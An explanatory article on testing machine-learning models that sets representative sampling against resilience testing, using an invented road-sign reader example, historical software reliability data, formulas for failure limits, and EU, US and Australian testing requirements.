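# Representativeness and resilience in testing AI models: how the two requirements interact

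## What representativeness and resilience mean, and how they interact

A test of an AI model is representative if its inputs resemble those the model will receive in use, in about the same proportions. A model is resilient if it keeps working, or soon recovers, when it meets inputs or disruptions for which nobody prepared it. People who build, buy or regulate a model generally want evidence of both before they rely on it, and they usually have to get it from the same test data and budget. This creates a conflict, because a test made up of ordinary inputs contains few of the unexpected ones needed to assess resilience, and adding more of them makes the test less representative.

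### Basic terms

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. For a model that reads road signs, the examples, called training data, are many thousands of photographs, each labelled with the right answer. To find out how well the training worked, a tester runs the model on a test set of labelled photographs that the developer kept out of training, and counts the wrong answers. The procedure for deciding which answers are wrong is called the oracle. It may be a list of labels, an automatic check or a panel of reviewers. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the oracle's judgement of it because an oracle can miss real failures and mark acceptable answers as wrong.

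A distribution describes which inputs can occur and how probable each one is. Developers commonly split one collection of data into a training part and a test part, so that both come from the same distribution. The test score then measures how well the model learned the patterns in that collection. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that this score does not guarantee how the model will behave in deployment, where the inputs may follow a different distribution.

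For a claim about deployment the tester needs the operational profile: the inputs and conditions the model will meet in use, with the probability of each. A representative sample is a set of test inputs whose frequencies match that profile. The operational failure rate is the probability that the model fails on the next input from the profile. In symbols, if P(x) is the probability of input x in use, and F(x) is 1 when the model fails on x and 0 when it succeeds, then

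operational failure rate = sum over all x of P(x) × F(x).

Testers can't run a model on every possible input, but they can use a representative sample. Each kind of input is about as common in the sample as it is in use, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the model's failure rate in use.

Other terms concern unusual inputs. An unseen input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The two categories overlap but are not the same. A sign half buried in snow may be a very rare member of the distribution from which the developer collected photographs, yet be missing from the photographs themselves. A sign from a country where the developer never collected anything is out-of-distribution. A stress set is a set of test inputs that the tester picked because they are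 rare, hard or missing from past records, regardless of how often they occur in use. A condition, which statisticians would call a stratum, is a named part of the input space, such as fog or night, that the tester samples and reports separately.

A model's good performance on one kind of input is weak evidence that it will perform well on another. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) distinguish three properties: correctness on new inputs from the training distribution, generalization to a slightly different distribution, and robustness to small perturbations, whether designed by an attacker or meant to mimic natural ones. These properties do not always improve together, and under certain conditions correctness and robustness trade off. They conclude that testers may need different test sets for different properties.

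### The Defense Department's definitions

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) includes both representativeness and resilience in its April 2024 framework for testing AI models. The framework groups them with other interrelated aspects of model performance under the name "performance iceberg". CDAO (2024) announced the framework on 20 May 2024, along with companion frameworks on human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing.

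In that framework, representativeness is the match between the data and the operations in which the model will be used. Robustness is performance outside the training conditions. For example, a sign-reading model is robust if it copes with fog after training only on clear days. Resilience is recovery after an event that has degraded performance. The model is resilient if it misreads everything while ice covers the lens but reads normally a minute after the heater has cleared it.

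In looser common usage, people often call a model resilient when it merely copes with inputs it never saw in training, which the framework would call robustness. Older engineering usage doesn't clearly separate the two either. The IEEE definition that Ghamizi and colleagues quote describes robustness as working correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful surroundings, and has no separate word for recovering after a breakdown. Resilience testing covers both senses. In the wide sense, resilience means keeping the required performance under inputs and disruptions the model was not prepared for, or regaining it afterwards. "Recovery" is the better word for the regaining alone, and it needs its own tests, in which the tester deliberately causes a disruption and observes what follows. Robustness describes how well performance holds while the inputs or conditions differ from those of training.

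Representativeness is a property of data, and resilience is a property of a model, so a resilient model can be tested on representative data. The two requirements conflict when someone chooses the test inputs.

### An invented example: the road-sign reader

Suppose a carmaker wants to test a model that reads road signs. The model is used in three conditions and performs much better in some than in others. All figures in this example are invented.

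| Condition | Share of inputs in use | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution to the operational failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 1% | 0.90 percentage points |
| Night rain | 9% | 5% | 0.45 percentage points |
| Fog | 1% | 40% | 0.40 percentage points |
| All inputs | 100% | | 1.75% |

Each contribution is the share of inputs multiplied by the failure rate, and the contributions add up to an operational failure rate of 1.75%. The carmaker could truthfully say both that the model reads more than 98% of signs correctly and that it is close to useless in fog. Clear weather, where the model performs best, still produces about half of all failures because it is so common.

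### How the requirements affect each other

**Using more labelled tests for one requirement leaves fewer for the other.** Suppose the carmaker has the budget for 1,000 photographs with reliable labels. A representative sample would contain about 900 clear scenes, 90 of night rain and 10 of fog. Ten photographs are too few to estimate the failure rate in fog reliably. If the true rate were 40%, about nine samples in ten would show between two and six failures, so the tester's estimate could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 60%. Moving 300 of the photographs from clear weather to fog would make the fog estimate much more precise. But it would leave fewer tests for clear weather, which makes up most of the driving, and the sample would no longer match the operational profile.

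**Estimating risk from stress failures requires operational frequencies.** In that rearranged batch of 600 clear, 90 rainy and 310 foggy photographs, the tester should expect failures on about 13% of the inputs. The model has not changed, and a driver would still see failures on 1.75%. The test figure is higher only because of the tester's choice of photographs. To estimate risk, the tester has to correct the results for the difference between how often inputs came up in testing and how often they occur in use, which statisticians call reweighting.

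The same dependence on frequencies applies to language models, whose users differ much more than drivers do. Zhao reports an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. By a simple weighted average, a user whose work was 90% easier material would get a right answer about 87% of the time, and a user with the proportions reversed about 59%. These mixes are hypothetical, as were those in the evaluation, where changing the assumed mix substantially changed the inferred reliability. A model with several kinds of user therefore has no single operational failure rate, and a stress result that is alarming for one kind of user may hardly matter to another.

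**A sample from past records has the same gaps as those records.** Representative samples usually come from logs of earlier use. If the carmaker's test fleet had driven only in summer and recorded no fog, a perfectly random sample from its log would contain only clear weather and night rain, and would give a failure rate of about 1.36%, which is more than a fifth too low. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure look more precise. Zhao lists several shortcomings of deployment records for language models: important groups of tasks may be sparse, privacy limits how much can be known about individual users, and the feedback that people leave is selective. Only inputs chosen because they are missing from the records can fill such gaps. A stress set of these inputs then helps make the test representative, so the two requirements don't always compete.

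**A changed environment can make an unseen input common.** If the carmaker starts selling cars on a foggy coast, where fog makes up 10% of driving instead of 1% and clear weather falls to 81%, the same model's operational failure rate rises from 1.75% to about 5.3%. A tester who already has a reliable failure rate for fog can easily calculate the new rate, since only the weights have changed, but it can't be calculated from the old overall average alone.

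Success in one setting is weaker evidence about a similar setting for digital systems than for most mechanical ones. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that digital systems behave discretely, and that failure-free operation in one context usually does not allow a claim about another, similar one. Learned models may be worse in this respect. The Defense Department's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), says that machine-learning systems often change chaotically in response to small variations in input, and that no underlying theory exists to predict performance between and beyond the tested points. Good scores in clear weather and in night rain are therefore weak evidence about performance in fog, even though fog might seem similar.

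### Failure-finding tests and acceptance tests

Software engineers were already debating this in the 1990s for conventional programs. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes two kinds of testing with different goals. Debug testing looks for defects in a program so that somebody can remove them. Operational testing is meant to build confidence that the program is reliable enough for its purpose. The tester feeds the program the same mix of inputs it will get in service and waits for failures. Zhao makes the same division for AI models, calling the two kinds debug testing and acceptance testing. Plainer names are failure-finding test, for a test designed to expose as many or as varied failures as possible, and acceptance test, for a test designed to support a claim about how often the model will fail in use.

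Zhao compares the difference to that between a driving lesson and a driving test. In a lesson, the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner gets wrong, while an examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble real driving. A lesson spent entirely on hill starts would be a poor basis for estimating the learner's accident rate.

A failure-finding test naturally uses a stress set, while an acceptance test uses a representative sample. The classic explanation of why even a long list of failures can't serve both purposes comes from Ed Adams's study of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products, published in 1984. Adams could estimate how much use it took, on average, for a given fault to cause a failure. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most fault data include no measure of usage, and that Adams had one because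 IBM charged its customers by machine use.

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce the data, averaged here over the nine products:

| Average years of use before one such fault causes a failure | Share of fixes | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
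| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. The last column is each class's share of fixes divided by its number of years, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The two rarest classes made up 61.6% of the fixes but account for 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see, while the two most frequent classes made up 1.4% of the fixes and account for 53.7% of the failures. The 5,000-year class took between 31% and 35% of the fixes in each of the nine products. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, similarly summarises the study as showing that a third of the faults failed so rarely that in practice they never failed, and that around 2% of the faults caused most of the observed failures.

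Zhao illustrates this with arithmetic. Removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100 ÷ 5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2 failures a year, which is ten times as much. A team that reported only how many faults it had fixed would make the 100 repairs look better. Those repairs might even do harm. Hatton, citing Adams, mentions experiments in which one correction in seven was itself faulty. At that rate, 100 repairs would introduce about 14 new faults, and nobody would know beforehand how often those would cause failures.

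From the same table, Cobb and Mills also calculated that testing by expected usage improves the average time between failures 21 times as fast as coverage testing, in which the tester tries to exercise every path through the program. The figure deserves some suspicion, because they assumed that coverage testing is exactly as likely to find a 5,000-year fault as a frequent one, and because they were arguing for Cleanroom engineering, a development method that relies heavily on usage testing. Many practitioners were not persuaded. Frankl and colleagues describe developers of flight-control software as profoundly disturbed by the suggestion that they give up debug testing, and the testing specialist Boris Beizer attacked Cleanroom as a source of false confidence.

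Frankl and colleagues tried to settle the dispute mathematically by comparing how reliable a program would be after its developers had removed every failure that each method exposed. They found that either method can do better. Failure-finding does better when the tester's hunches about where the faults lie are sound and those faults matter in use. It does worse when it uncovers many trivial problems, so the method that finds the most failures sometimes does not produce the most reliable program. The advantage of acceptance testing depends on the test inputs being representative of use. Each method therefore relies on an assumption that its own results cannot confirm, either the tester's hunches about faults or the operational profile.

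Adams's exact percentages surely do not carry over to learned models, since he studied conventional programs in which an engineer could trace a failure to a piece of code and repair it. Even for such programs, Frankl and colleagues found "fault" too vague for mathematics, because different engineers will repair the same failure in different ways. They worked instead with failure regions, which are sets of inputs that a single change fixes. The notion of a fault is even vaguer for a neural network. Ghamizi and colleagues observe that any input on which a model fails has many near-copies on which it fails in the same way, and that developers repair models by retraining them on more data instead of editing a line of code. A tester could therefore push a count of failing inputs almost as high as they like by generating more near-copies. The argument from frequency does not depend on Adams's percentages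 or on a precise definition of a fault. It rests on the fact that users' experience depends on how often the failing inputs come up, which a count of failures leaves out.

Ghamizi and colleagues examined 30 papers on testing deep-learning models from leading software-engineering venues. In 21 of them, the proposed technique improved none of the three properties that Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish. Nineteen of those 21 papers aimed to generate new test inputs, and they judged the inputs by how much of the model the inputs exercised. None of the 30 papers measured whether the generated inputs helped the model generalize to a different distribution.

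A single test campaign can serve as both an acceptance test and a failure-finding test if the tester plans the sampling for both. Zhao suggests testing failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use and reweighting the outcomes afterwards.

### The case against averages

Adams's data strongly support putting frequency first. Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google Research argue that machine learning has taken this too far. They object that an ordinary accuracy score is an average that gives every input the same weight, treats every context as the same, and counts every error as equally bad.

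When every test input has equal weight, common cases affect the score most and rare ones least. If people appear in only a small fraction of the test images, errors on those images hardly change the score. Ignoring context means that a missed stop sign counts the same on an empty road as it does with a cyclist at the junction. Treating all errors alike means that a driving system loses no more for failing to recognise a pedestrian than for failing to recognise a can in the road. A system with 99% accuracy may have severe vulnerabilities in the remaining 1%, and some researchers hold that rare events are often the ones with unsafe outcomes. Guida and Mauri proposed going beyond averages as early as 1986, by testing language systems on a random sample and also on a separate set of sentences that express one meaning in many different wordings.

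Most of this is compatible with Adams, although it looks like a flat contradiction. Adams measured how often faults cause failures, and calculations based on those measurements treat every failure as equally serious. Frankl and colleagues say they measure a bug's importance only by its contribution to unreliability, not by the consequences of failure, but they add that the same analysis could be run separately for failures of a given severity. Zhao's sample claim for a customer-support model has that form, since it puts a limit on the probability of failures at or above a stated severity.

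For the road-sign reader, fog produces 0.40 of the 1.75 percentage points, or 23% of the failures. Suppose that a misread sign in fog does on average twenty times as much harm as one elsewhere, because the driver can't see the hazard it warns about. Fog then accounts for 86% of the expected harm, although the failure rates and frequencies haven't changed. Ranking the three conditions by harm therefore still requires the operational profile, along with a severity for each kind of failure.

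Severity weights answer only part of the objection, because they apply only to failures that somebody has already found. Suppose the sign reader had a dangerous failure that occurs on one input in 100,000. A representative test of 10,000 inputs would miss it about nine times in ten, and the tester would then have no severity to assign and no reason to look further. Rostamzadeh and colleagues believe that distribution-driven testing actively discourages developers from looking for such corner cases, which seems a very strong argument for failure-finding tests. But a failure-finding test can't show how often the failure occurs in use. Without that rate, a carmaker that has found the failure still does not know whether to expect it once in the lifetime of the whole fleet or every week.

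## Writing both requirements so that a test can settle them

If a contract asks only for "representative test data" and a "resilient model", no test result could show that the supplier has broken it. The definitions in the Defense Department's 2024 framework are a start, but a requirement also needs limits. Before testing begins, the buyer and the supplier have to agree on what the data should represent, what the model should do with inputs it wasn't prepared for, and how many failures are acceptable.

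### Miniature or coverage

Statisticians use "representative" in several ways. Kruskal and Mosteller surveyed its uses in a series of articles that began with *Representative sampling* (1979), and found nine common definitions, according to the course notes *Statistics and language*. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) mentions five of them. The word can be mere praise for the data, or it can mean that nobody favoured some cases over others when choosing, or that the chosen case is typical. The other two meanings matter most to a tester. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with everything in its true proportions, or it can cover the population's variety, with enough of every kind to study.

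In the 1890s, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær faced colleagues who doubted that a partial count could stand in for a full one. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, he believed that rational selection procedures could produce "miniature populations" and support accurate conclusions about the whole. Coverage has more recent advocates in machine learning. Chasalow and Levy cite Buolamwini and Raji, who call a dataset "user-representative" if it contains every subgroup of users in equal numbers, even when the subgroups differ greatly in size.

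The two meanings of "representative" require different test sets. Suppose the carmaker from the road-sign example tests the model on 900 photographs. A miniature would have 810 of clear weather, 81 of night rain and 9 of fog, and the tester should expect about 16 failures, or 1.75%. A coverage set would have 300 of each, and the tester should expect 138 failures, or 15.3%. If the contract allowed "at most 3% failures on a representative test set", the same model would probably pass on the miniature and almost certainly fail on the coverage set. Either side could defend its choice of test set with a respectable definition of "representative".

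Typicality is a riskier standard than either. Chasalow and Levy recount how Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for *Middletown*, their 1929 study of American life. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible", but also one with few black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They then left the black residents out of their results. At least one newspaper still described the book's picture as representative of millions of Americans. A carmaker that collected photographs of "typical" roads could likewise leave out every road it considered odd and still call the collection representative.

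No sample can be a perfect miniature of the population because, as Chasalow and Levy point out, it would have to match on every variable and every combination of variables. A sample with the right share of fog can have the wrong share of temporary signs, and a sample with the right share of both can still have too few temporary signs in fog. The requirement therefore has to name the variables on which the sample must match.

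Jerzy Neyman avoided part of the problem in 1934 by applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling and estimation instead of the sample. In modern probability sampling, statisticians can give some units a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know those chances and reweight the results. By this standard, the set of 300, 300 and 300 can come from a representative method even though it is not a miniature. This seems the most useful meaning for testers, because they can include extra foggy photographs and still produce an estimate for ordinary driving.

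A requirement that somebody could check might then read as follows:

> The test photographs come from driving in Germany and Poland between January and December 2026. The tester drew them at random from the fleet's log, separately for each weather condition. After weighting, the share of each weather condition, road type and hour of day is within one percentage point of its share in that log.

An auditor with access to the log could check whether this statement is true. The statement includes the place and period because, as Chasalow and Levy stress, data that represent a population at one time may not represent it later. It also includes the log because machine-learning researchers often call a subset "representative" when it resembles the dataset it came from, even if that dataset has gaps.

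In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) advise US defence evaluators that a test set should both contain the important characteristics of the data, such as sensor type, time of day and weather, and reflect how likely each one is. They concede that evaluators may not fully know these likelihoods and that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. They therefore suggest also measuring performance on subsets of the test data, which is informative even when evaluators are unsure how common each subset will be.

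### Five kinds of unseen input

"Resilient" needs a different kind of precision, because the right response depends on why the input is unfamiliar. For testing purposes, unseen inputs and events fall into five kinds:

| Kind | Road-sign example | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but within the intended use | A sign half buried in snow | Read it correctly |
| Foreseeable shift | The carmaker starts selling cars on a foggy coast | Stay within a failure limit agreed for that shift |
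| Outside the intended use | A country whose signs the carmaker never meant the model to read | Decline to read the sign, or hand over to the driver |
| Deliberate attack | Stickers that somebody designed to turn a stop sign into a speed limit | Read the sign correctly, or flag it as suspect |
| Disruption | Ice on the lens | Warn the driver, then read normally again within a set time |

Brown and colleagues instead divide robustness by how the data differ, whether through small perturbations or shifts in distribution, and want performance to degrade gracefully under both. The table divides it by what the model should do, because the oracle requires that information.

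Whether an output is right can depend on the kind of input. Handing over to the driver is correct in a country the carmaker excluded but a failure in ordinary snow. A model that handed over on every input would never misread a sign, so the oracle has to count needless handovers within the intended use as failures, though perhaps as mild ones. Outside the intended use, the oracle should count a confident guess as a failure even if it happens to be right.

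Both parties should fix the limits of the intended use before they see any results. Otherwise the carmaker could respond to the 40% failure rate in fog by declaring fog outside the intended use. Without any change to the model, the overall failure rate would drop from 1.75% to 1.36%, and the worst condition would be night rain, at 5%. Excluding fog may be reasonable, but the carmaker would then have to show that the model recognises fog and hands over control.

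Requirements for attacks and disruptions have to be written differently. The frequency of an input in past driving is a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker deliberately looks for inputs on which the model fails. A testable requirement limits what the attacker can do. For example, it could require that testers who may cover up to a tenth of a sign with stickers, and who get 100 attempts per sign, fool the model on no more than 5% of signs. A requirement for disruptions needs a recovery time as well as a failure rate, such as a return to normal performance within 60 seconds after the heater has cleared the lens.

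### Three ways to limit failures

For rare inputs and foreseeable shifts, a requirement can take one of three forms. Let P(c) be the share of inputs in use that belong to condition c, and r(c) the model's failure rate in that condition.

An overall limit, A, restricts the operational failure rate:

sum over all c of P(c) × r(c) ≤ A

This form is closest to what users experience on average, but it doesn't reflect where the failures occur. With a limit of 3%, the road-sign reader would be acceptable even if it misread every sign in fog, because its overall rate would be 2.35%. The limit also affects what developers work on. Brown and colleagues warn that developers have a strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets, and halving the failure rate in clear weather lowers the overall rate by 0.45 percentage points, while making the model perfect in fog lowers it by only 0.40.

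A per-condition limit, B, applies to each condition separately:

r(c) ≤ B for every named condition c

This protects the driver in fog, but it takes no account of frequency. A model that failed on 14% of inputs in every condition would meet a 15% limit and be useless. The limit also doesn't cover conditions that nobody named. If the model reads most foggy signs well but fails on nearly all the ones at night, a single figure for fog can hide the problem. Splitting fog into day and night would reveal it, but each split needs more test data.

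A shift limit, C, restricts the failure rate under the worst profile within a stated distance, d, of the expected one:

maximum, over all profiles Q with distance(P, Q) ≤ d, of [sum over all c of Q(c) × r(c)] ≤ C

A convenient distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(c) and Q(c), which statisticians call the total variation distance. It equals the share of inputs that would have to change condition to turn one profile into the other. The worst profile is then easy to find. It moves as many inputs as the distance allows from the condition with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest. As long as the best condition has that many inputs to lose,

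worst failure rate = expected failure rate + d × (highest r(c) − lowest r(c))

For the road-sign reader, this is 1.75% + d × 39%. If nine percentage points of driving move from clear weather to fog, the rate is about 5.3%, the same as on the foggy coast. The rate stays within 3% only if no more than about 3.2 points move, so fog could rise from 1% of driving to about 4.2% at most.

The overall and per-condition limits are the two extremes of the shift limit. If d is zero, the limit applies only to the expected profile. If d is so large that all driving could take place in fog, the worst failure rate is that of the worst condition.

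A shift limit depends heavily on how the parties define the profiles. If weight can move between individual inputs instead of conditions, the worst profile puts all the shifted weight on inputs the model gets wrong, and the result is the expected failure rate plus d for any model that has failures. A nine-point shift would then add nine points to the failure rate of a model with one weak spot and of a model with fifty, which makes the calculation pointless. Even with sensible conditions, the formula assumes that r(c) stays the same after the shift, but coastal fog may be thicker than the fog in the test. It also treats all shifts of the same size as equally plausible.

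All three forms can include severity weights. If s(c) is the average harm of a failure in condition c, the tester replaces r(c) with s(c) × r(c) and limits expected harm instead of failures. If we again assume that a misread sign in fog does twenty times as much harm as one elsewhere, the nine-point shift to fog that triples the failure rate multiplies the expected harm by almost nine. A per-condition harm limit that allows a 15% failure rate in clear weather would allow only 0.75% in fog.

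Under a weighted harm limit, a developer can make up for one severe failure by removing twenty mild ones. Buyers who will not accept this exchange can set a separate, much lower limit for severe failures, with no offsetting.

### A pass rule for the road-sign reader

The carmaker could combine two of the forms in one pass rule:

> The model passes if its operational failure rate is at most 3% and its failure rate is at most 15% in each of clear weather, night rain and fog, with each limit shown at 95% confidence.

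The numbers are invented, like the rest of the example. The overall limit rules out a model that is mediocre everywhere, and the per-condition limit rules out one that almost always fails in fog. The per-condition limit also offers some protection against shifts, because if none of the three conditions has a failure rate above 15%, no mixture of them can either.

"Shown at 95% confidence" means that a model whose true failure rate exceeds a limit would pass the test for that limit at most 5% of the time. For a limit of 3% and a representative sample of 1,000 photographs, the tester could therefore accept at most 20 failures. A model with 25 failures would not pass, even though 2.5% is below 3%, because a model with a true rate slightly above 3% would have 25 or fewer failures more than 5% of the time.

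The same reasoning gives a minimum number of photographs. Ten foggy photographs cannot show that the failure rate in fog is at most 15%, because a model that misreads 15% of foggy signs would get all ten right about one time in five. At least 19 are needed, and 19 are enough only if the model reads them all correctly.

Having four limits does not make it easier for a bad model to pass, because a model that exceeds any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But good models fail more often as limits are added. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing the test for each of three conditions, and the tests are independent, it has a 73% chance of passing all three. With ten conditions, that falls to 35%. A buyer who keeps adding conditions without adding test data will eventually reject most good models.

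The rule covers only rare inputs and shifts among the three conditions. The contract would need further clauses for handing over outside the intended use, for attacks and for recovery.

### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act covers representativeness and resilience in separate articles, both for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible, given the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as that purpose requires. Developers must identify gaps in the data and how to address them. For systems that involve no training, the data-quality rules apply only to the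 test data.

In Article 10, "sufficiently representative" could mean that a dataset is a miniature of the population or that it covers the population's range, though the completeness requirement points towards coverage. The article also allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria together, which seems to permit using a representative sample alongside a stress set.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out performance requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the developer measured it. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which developers may address with backup or fail-safe plans, among other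 means. They must also resist attackers who try to alter their behaviour, for example with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the robustness and cybersecurity provisions as requiring resilience against performance disruptions. The article doesn't specify a failure rate, a recovery time or a list of disruptions. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

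Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates back. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for that article.

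Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows it, their system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development.

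The unfinished standards also treat representativeness and robustness separately. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists dataset quality, accuracy and robustness as separate areas in its request. The *Artificial Intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards body, describes a draft on dataset quality, prEN 18284, that defines metrics for representativeness. Robustness has its own document, and a different DIN committee is responsible for it. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives the start date of that project as 4 August 2026, almost two years after the dataset project. Developers who don't want to wait can use existing international standards. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists published series on data quality and on the robustness of neural networks. But following these standards brings no presumption of compliance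 unless the EU adopts them as harmonised standards.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), which advises government test teams, asks testers to help write requirements that are testable in practice as well as in principle, so that a team can build a viable test programme around them. For example, a limit of one failure per million foggy signs is testable in principle, but showing it at 95% confidence would take about three million foggy photographs with no failures. The guidebook also warns that frequent changes to a system make it harder to generalise from particular tests. Its executive summary recommends involving testers early and adding mathematical verification methods, but does not suggest how to divide effort between ordinary and stress inputs.

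Australia's criteria for government agencies are more specific about test methods. *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep formal test data separate from development data and to define how they decide whether a test case has passed. If a system's output varies from run to run, that may mean repeating the case many times and setting a threshold. If no exact right answer exists, testers can change the input and check how the output changes, for instance whether the facts in the output stay the same. *Statement 28* requires agencies to cause faults on purpose (fault injection) and to test with incorrect or harmful inputs, simulated edge cases and extreme conditions.

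Agencies "must" run many of these stress tests. Statement 26 says only that they "should" have a strategy for test adequacy, and the same "should" covers recording how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases. An agency could therefore meet every "must" in the two statements without ever testing a system on inputs at their real frequencies.

The two EU articles and the two Australian statements don't specify how to balance representativeness against resilience, how much of a test budget should go to each, or what to do with a model that meets only one requirement. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators always have to balance the cost of more test data against better performance, lower uncertainty and more robustness, and that the cost depends on the application. For now, whoever writes the requirement has to choose the balance, and under the AI Act that includes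 deciding what "sufficiently" and "appropriate" mean in numbers.

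## Building a representative sample and knowing its limits

To build a representative sample, the tester chooses the variables on which the test data must match the model's use, which a contract may already name. The tester then estimates how common each condition is, collects a sample of photographs, keeps it separate from the training data and checks that it matches. Even a sample that passes every check can miss rare conditions and rare failures, and a few short formulas show how much it can miss.

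### Choosing the variables

Besides the sensor, time of day and weather, Brown and colleagues list the physical characteristics of the objects the model has to recognise. For the road-sign reader, these characteristics would include the type and age of the sign.

Five kinds of weather, four times of day, six road types and ten types of sign already make 1,200 combinations, more than a sample of 1,000 photographs could cover. The variables worth keeping are those that predict how hard an input is. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the inputs into conditions of roughly uniform difficulty. If the tester manages this, a wrong mix of inputs within a condition has little effect on the test result.

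In their case study, Tunctürk and colleagues tested AI models that read a chemical's official web page and list its hazard statements. They sorted the chemicals by whether each had one statement or several. But the number of statements is part of the answer the model has to find, so nobody could sort a log of new requests this way without already knowing the answers. They acknowledge that a real deployment would need a substitute that is visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

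### Estimating the frequencies

Testers can first look to logs of earlier use to estimate how often each condition occurs. Where logs are missing or too narrow, they can collect new field data or ask experts. For example, a carmaker entering a new country could combine weather-service records of fog with traffic counts.

A short log leaves the frequencies uncertain, and Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If a log has M entries and m of them belong to a condition, the expected share of that condition lies between

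m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

The number s is the weight given to prior opinion, as though the assessor had seen s more entries without knowing their conditions. With s = 2 and a log of 200 trips, two of them foggy, the share of fog is between 1% and 2%. If the extra fog replaces clear weather, the road-sign reader's operational failure rate is between about 1.75% and 2.1%. The entries should be trips instead of photographs, because a thousand photographs from one foggy morning are little evidence of how often fog occurs.

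The interval does not account for gaps in the log. If a fleet drove only in summer, the formula applied to 100,000 entries would give an upper limit of 0.002% for the share of fog, so the tester has to check separately for missing seasons, places and users.

### Drawing the sample and keeping it apart

The tester then draws inputs at random, knowing each input's chance of selection. The sample must be large enough that a second sample would give a similar result. For the road-sign reader, 1,000 independent photographs would usually give a failure rate between 1.0% and 2.6%, and 10,000 would usually give one between 1.5% and 2.0%.

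The developer must not train on these inputs. Brown and colleagues warn that when data are expensive, teams are tempted to use all of them for training, which makes the model appear better than it is. They want a separate evaluator to hold test data that the developer has never seen. The carmaker would also be wise to split its data by trip instead of by photograph. Otherwise the model could be trained on one picture of a sign and tested on the next frame of the same sign.

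Keeping test data separate from training data is harder for language models, because their training data may include much of the public internet. The hazard classifications in the chemical study are public, so the models may have learned them in training. Tunctürk and colleagues told the models to use only the page they were given but could not enforce this, so part of the score may reflect what the models had already learned.

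Keeping a test set separate from the training data does not by itself make it resemble the data the model will be used on. *When not to use machine learning* (Carbone, 2022) gives the example of scientists who develop a model on cheap computer simulations and then apply it to laboratory measurements.

### Checking the match

The simplest check is to take a fresh batch of field inputs, count how many belong to each condition, and compare the shares with those in the weighted test set. A fresh batch is better than the log that supplied the test set, because a random sample will resemble the log it was drawn from even if that log differs from current use.

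This check covers only conditions that somebody has named. For the rest, Carbone recommends mixing two datasets, picking items at random and seeing whether a person can tell which dataset each came from. A classifier can do the same job on a larger scale:

1. Take equal numbers of test inputs and field inputs, and label each with its origin.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the origin.
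3. Let it sort the other half.

If the two sources match, the classifier can only guess and will be right about 50% of the time. If it does reliably better, the sample does not match. Neither check requires the right answer for each field input, so the tester can use unlabelled photographs.

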